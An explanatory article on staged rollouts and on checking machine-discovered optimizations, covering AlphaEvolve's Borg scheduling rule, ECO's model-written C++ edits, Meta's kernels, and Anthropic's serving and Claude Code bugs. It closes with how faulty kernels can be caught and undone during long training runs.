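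### How a staged rollout works

A typical rollout has five stages:

1. Engineers run the new version in a simulator, or replay recorded work through it, without affecting any users.
2. They give it a small share of live traffic, such as 1%.
3. They compare it with a control group, which consists of similar requests that the old version handles at the same time.
4. If errors, delays or costs reach a limit set in advance, software switches the traffic back to the old version.
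5. Otherwise, the engineers increase the share step by step until the new version handles everything.

The control group matters because live traffic keeps changing. If engineers switched every machine to a new version on a Friday evening and processor use fell by 5%, the weekend might explain the drop. If they kept some machines on the old version over the same period, the weekend would affect both groups.

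The size of the first group limits which faults it can reveal. Suppose 1% of requests normally fail, and the engineers send 10,000 requests to the new version. About 100 should fail, give or take 10 by chance. If the limit is 130 failures, a version that fails on 1.5% of requests will reach it about 95% of the time, but a version that fails on 1.1% will reach it only about 3% of the time. With a million requests, the version with the 1.1% failure rate would cause about 11,000 failures instead of 10,000. Chance would explain a difference of only about 100, so the fault would be obvious.

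Some faults also take time to appear. A program that slowly fills its memory can run well for hours before it crashes. Engineers therefore often keep a change at one stage for a fixed time, called a soak period, before expanding it.

### How Borg's new rule ranks machines

A machine in one of Google's data centres that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call the idle processors stranded. AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing ranking rule and found one that strands less. For each machine, it computes

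score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job needs and m is the share of its free memory. As Novikov and colleagues explain, Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account.

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory. Machines A and B have room for it, and machine C does not.

| Machine | Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score |
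|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 1 | 4 GB | 2 | 2 | −6.0 |

The rule ranks A above B. After taking the job, A would still have 2 CPUs and 8 GB, exactly enough for another job of the same size. B would have 18 CPUs but only 2 GB, so most of its processors could go unused for lack of memory.

Most of the difference comes from m/c + c/m. This sum is 2 when c and m are equal and grows without limit as the ratio between them grows, so the rule favors machines whose free CPU and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The other part, c + m, favors machines with more room, but it can't exceed 2 on any machine that can hold the job.

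Between two equally balanced machines, the rule therefore picks the emptier one. A machine with 40 CPUs and 160 GB free would score −2.1 and be chosen over A. This may not suit every company, because filling the fuller machine first would keep the emptier one free for a large job. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity.

The formula does not check whether the job fits, so machine C scores better than B even though it has only half of what the job needs. In practice the rule never ranks machine C, because Borg first removes machines that are too small for the job. Ranking the remaining machines very badly could still waste enough capacity to keep important jobs waiting.

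### From the simulator to the whole fleet

Before the fleet-wide rollout, Google's simulator replayed snapshots of past workloads, including recent ones that the search had not used. Such a replay can miss some effects. For example, two jobs on the same machine can slow each other down, which records of them running separately may not show. Measurements after deployment include these effects, and Novikov and colleagues report that the measurements confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers 0.7% of computing resources, which would equal 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million identical ones.

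The white paper doesn't give the simulator's estimate or report whether Google used a control group. If Google only compared the fleet before and after the change, a shift in the mix of jobs could have produced or hidden a difference of 0.7%. Leaving the old rule in some data centres for a few weeks would have avoided this problem. The figure is still fairly credible, because the simulator and the live measurements agreed and Google kept the rule in use for more than a year.

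Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the decision. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. The function is seven lines long, so an engineer can work out by hand why a job went to a particular machine. A reviewer can also spot awkward cases by reading it. For example, a job that requested no CPU would make the function, as printed, divide by zero. Borg may never give it such a job, but it would be much harder to identify such cases with a neural network.

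### Thousands of small edits

Google's scheduler needed one new rule, which experts could examine at length. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe a system that had to make thousands of changes safe. ECO searches Google's C++ code for known kinds of inefficiency and has a language model fix them. Each edit then goes through several checks:

1. Google's test system builds the code and runs every test that the edit affects. If the edit fails and neither simple automatic fixes nor the model can repair it, ECO abandons it.
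2. The model reviews the edit against a checklist of common mistakes.
3. The engineers who own the code decide whether to accept it.
4. Services adopt the new code gradually, while a profiler samples the performance of programs across the fleet.
5. If the edit causes problems, Google's tools can reverse it automatically. Alerts on the most performance-sensitive functions notify the ECO team.

The table shows what happened to three kinds of edit. The first removes unnecessary copies of data. The second removes repeated lookups in a map, which stores values under keys. The third reserves space for a list in advance, so the program doesn't have to keep moving it as it grows.

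| Outcome | Copies | Map lookups | Reserved space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without discussion | 40.0% | 4.9% | 40.9% |
| Accepted after discussion | 6.6% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Accepted, then reversed | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| Rejected by automatic checks | 16.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 35.8% | 46.6% | 22.9% |
| Other | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Human reviewers rejected about three-quarters of the map edits that reached them, even though those edits had passed the tests and the model's own review. Not all the rejected edits were wrong. Some reviewers disliked the style or doubted that the edit would save anything, and one rejected a correct edit after misreading the code.

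Tests can miss some of the model's mistakes with maps. Suppose a program stores the smallest value it has seen for each key. The original code checks whether the key exists, then stores the new value if it doesn't and the smaller of the old and new values if it does. The model sometimes removed the check. In C++, the remaining lookup would create a missing key with the value 0, so a first value of 5 would be stored as 0. A test that only used existing keys would still pass.

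Correct edits can also make a program slower. In a small experiment on three hand-written benchmarks, one edit slowed the code to 3% of its original speed. Lin and colleagues found that choosing the edit that changed the least code avoided all the large slowdowns but missed the largest speedup.

Google couldn't time each of ECO's production edits in isolation, so it used its fleet profiler to match the spread of each edit through running programs with changes in their performance. This is weaker evidence than a test in which only one thing differs, because a new release usually contains many other changes. The profiler did expose a serious mistake, however. A reviewer had replaced ECO's correct fix for a repeated map lookup with a different function, which greatly increased CPU use, and Google had to reverse the change.

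Google has accepted more than 6,400 of ECO's commits (sets of saved changes), which save the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. Fewer than 0.5% of these commits had to be reversed. This is a very good record, but it includes only the problems that somebody noticed. An edit that made code return a wrong value in a rare case might never have triggered an alert.

### Kernels at Meta and a database at Google

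Meta's KernelEvolve runs continuously in its production infrastructure and writes kernels for hundreds of models. *KernelEvolve* reports tests of 160 basic operations on three kinds of chip, from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta. The outputs matched PyTorch's within the chosen tolerances for all 480 combinations. This shows that the system can cover many operations, but the comparison has the same weaknesses as other tests on sampled inputs.

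The timings show why a faster kernel shouldn't automatically replace the old one everywhere. Meta compared a one-dimensional convolution kernel written by KernelEvolve with PyTorch's ordinary version and with a common workaround that treats the data as two-dimensional. A number below 1 means the new kernel is slower.

| Number format | Batch size | Channels | Length | Speed against ordinary version | Speed against workaround |
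|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,048 | 96 | 200 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 32-bit | 128 | 96 | 200 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| 16-bit | 64 | 768 | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

A team that already used the workaround would lose speed in the second case, and everyone would lose speed in the third. The production system therefore needs either a rule for choosing between the kernels or a model whose shapes stay within the range where the new kernel is faster.

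Kernel timings can also understate a benefit. Meta's recommendation models use more than 200 kinds of operation to prepare their data. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers and send it over the network. For one production model, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with the separate servers and at least 61 without them. A new kernel that is no faster than the CPU code could still be worth using if it makes those servers unnecessary, but engineers would see this benefit only by measuring whole requests.

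Google's database Spanner needs a similarly broad set of measurements. Spanner writes new data to storage in sorted files and regularly merges them, a process called compaction. Each merge rewrites old data. If users store 1 GB and the database writes 10 GB in total, its write amplification is 10. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had refined the rules for compaction and cut write amplification by 20%, which would lower it from 10 to 8 in this example.

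Rules that only decide which files to merge and when shouldn't change the stored data if the merging code is correct. But merging less often can leave more files to search, which may slow reads, and outdated data may take up space for longer. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for reads or space, and they don't describe the tests or the rollout. They are equally brief about new rules for what to remove from a cache, which AlphaEvolve found in two days instead of months. Google may have checked all of this carefully, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

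### A serving fault that dropped the likeliest word

In August and September 2025, a compiler fault made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. An AI-written change could fail in the same way, although the change that triggered this fault was not an AI-discovered optimization. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains the fault and two others from the same weeks.

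A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random from the most likely tokens. Finding those tokens takes time because the model runs across many chips. On Google's TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate operation that should have missed only very unlikely tokens. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

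Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "Nice" 4%. If the operation drops "Paris", the software picks "Lyon" 60% of the time and "Nice" 40% of the time. Either answer looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

An earlier workaround had hidden the fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added code to compensate. They later traced one cause to rounding. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. In a simplified case, a probability of 0.4010 becomes about 0.4004 in bfloat16. If one part of the program finds a maximum of 0.4010 and another searches for a 16-bit value at least that high, the search finds none. In August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed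 users to the faulty approximate operation.

Anthropic restored the earlier code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. Anthropic also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there.

The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result could also depend on unrelated operations or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The two other faults made it even harder to find. One sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. The other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

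InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. His criticism is reasonable, because an approximate search should always return the most likely token, even if it misses others. Engineers could test this at many batch sizes without choosing a tolerance. But they would have to test the complete compiled program, because the fault depended on the surrounding operations and might not appear in a small test.

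Anthropic switched to an exact operation and used 32-bit numbers in more places, which made serving slightly less efficient. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

### Why quality scores miss small errors

In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong word while solving a problem may notice and correct it, so its final answer still counts as right.

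Chance also hides small losses. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a fault spoils 1% of its answers, lowering its expected score to 79.2%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of 0.8 points would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Reducing that variation to 0.2 points would take about 40,000 questions.

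Comparing the two versions' next-token probabilities on the same text, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-51B and its parent, takes far less data. In the earlier example, the faulty version would reduce the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 0, which ordinary rounding can't explain. One such case is enough to start an investigation, whereas a slightly lower test score isn't. But the comparison has to include the batch sizes and settings that trigger the fault, which is a good reason to run it on live systems as well as before release.

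### An efficiency change that may have raised costs

Seven months later, Anthropic reported another fault in a change that had gone through many checks. The change was an optimization for the company's coding tool, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* doesn't say whether a model wrote it.

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each request. A cache saves the model from processing the same text every time, but the cache expires when a user is away for long enough. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed the tool to drop old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, since the model would have to process the conversation again anyway. A bug made the tool keep dropping it on every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

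The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release.

The bug also prevented the cache from working properly, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The optimization was meant to reduce costs, but it was probably increasing them for the affected sessions. With a control group, engineers could have detected this without measuring answer quality, by comparing how much text the model processed per session after a long break.

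A third change in the same report, an instruction to keep answers short, showed no visible loss in several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in scores on one evaluation. Anthropic now plans to use soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable.

AI companies also expect models to find improvements in training. Willison quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, in which the company predicts that Claude will discover "compute multipliers" entirely by itself. A multiplier of 4 would mean training the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The passage does not explain how the company would check such a discovery. Novikov and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's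 quality, but they give no details of the tests.

### Undoing a change in a training run

If a scheduling rule turns out to be bad, engineers can switch back to the old one. New jobs then immediately go to better machines, and the main loss is the capacity wasted before the switch. Reversing a serving change stops further bad answers but doesn't undo those users have already received.

A training run is much harder to repair because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If a faulty kernel corrupts the weights, switching back to the old kernel does not undo the damage. Further training may correct some of it, but the only sure remedy is to restore a checkpoint saved before the fault and repeat the training from there.

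Suppose engineers adopt a new kernel on day 20 of a 100-day run, and it shortens the remaining training by 1%, as AlphaEvolve's tiling rule did for Gemini, saving 0.8 days. If they discover on day 50 that the kernel was faulty and restart from day 20, they lose 30 days. On these figures, adopting the kernel mid-run makes sense only if the chance of such a fault is below about 2.7%. The chance may well be far lower for a change that doesn't alter the mathematical operation, but for a completely rewritten kernel, engineers would need strong evidence that it is below this threshold.

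Small errors that always point in the same direction are especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 steps adds an error of 0.0001, the errors add up to 1. If their signs are random, the errors partly cancel and typically total only about 0.01. A test that checks each step with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept a kernel with either kind of error.

A second full training run to serve as a control would double the cost. Engineers can instead train two small models, one with the optimized kernel and one with the reference kernel, and compare how their losses fall. However, a small model may not reproduce the tensor shapes or the number of steps that cause trouble in a large one. Engineers can also repeat an occasional step of the real run with the reference kernel and compare the resulting changes to the weights, checking for differences that are large or that consistently point in the same direction.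 If they do this every day and keep each day's copy of the model, they will lose about a day of training, instead of a month, to a fault that the comparison can detect.
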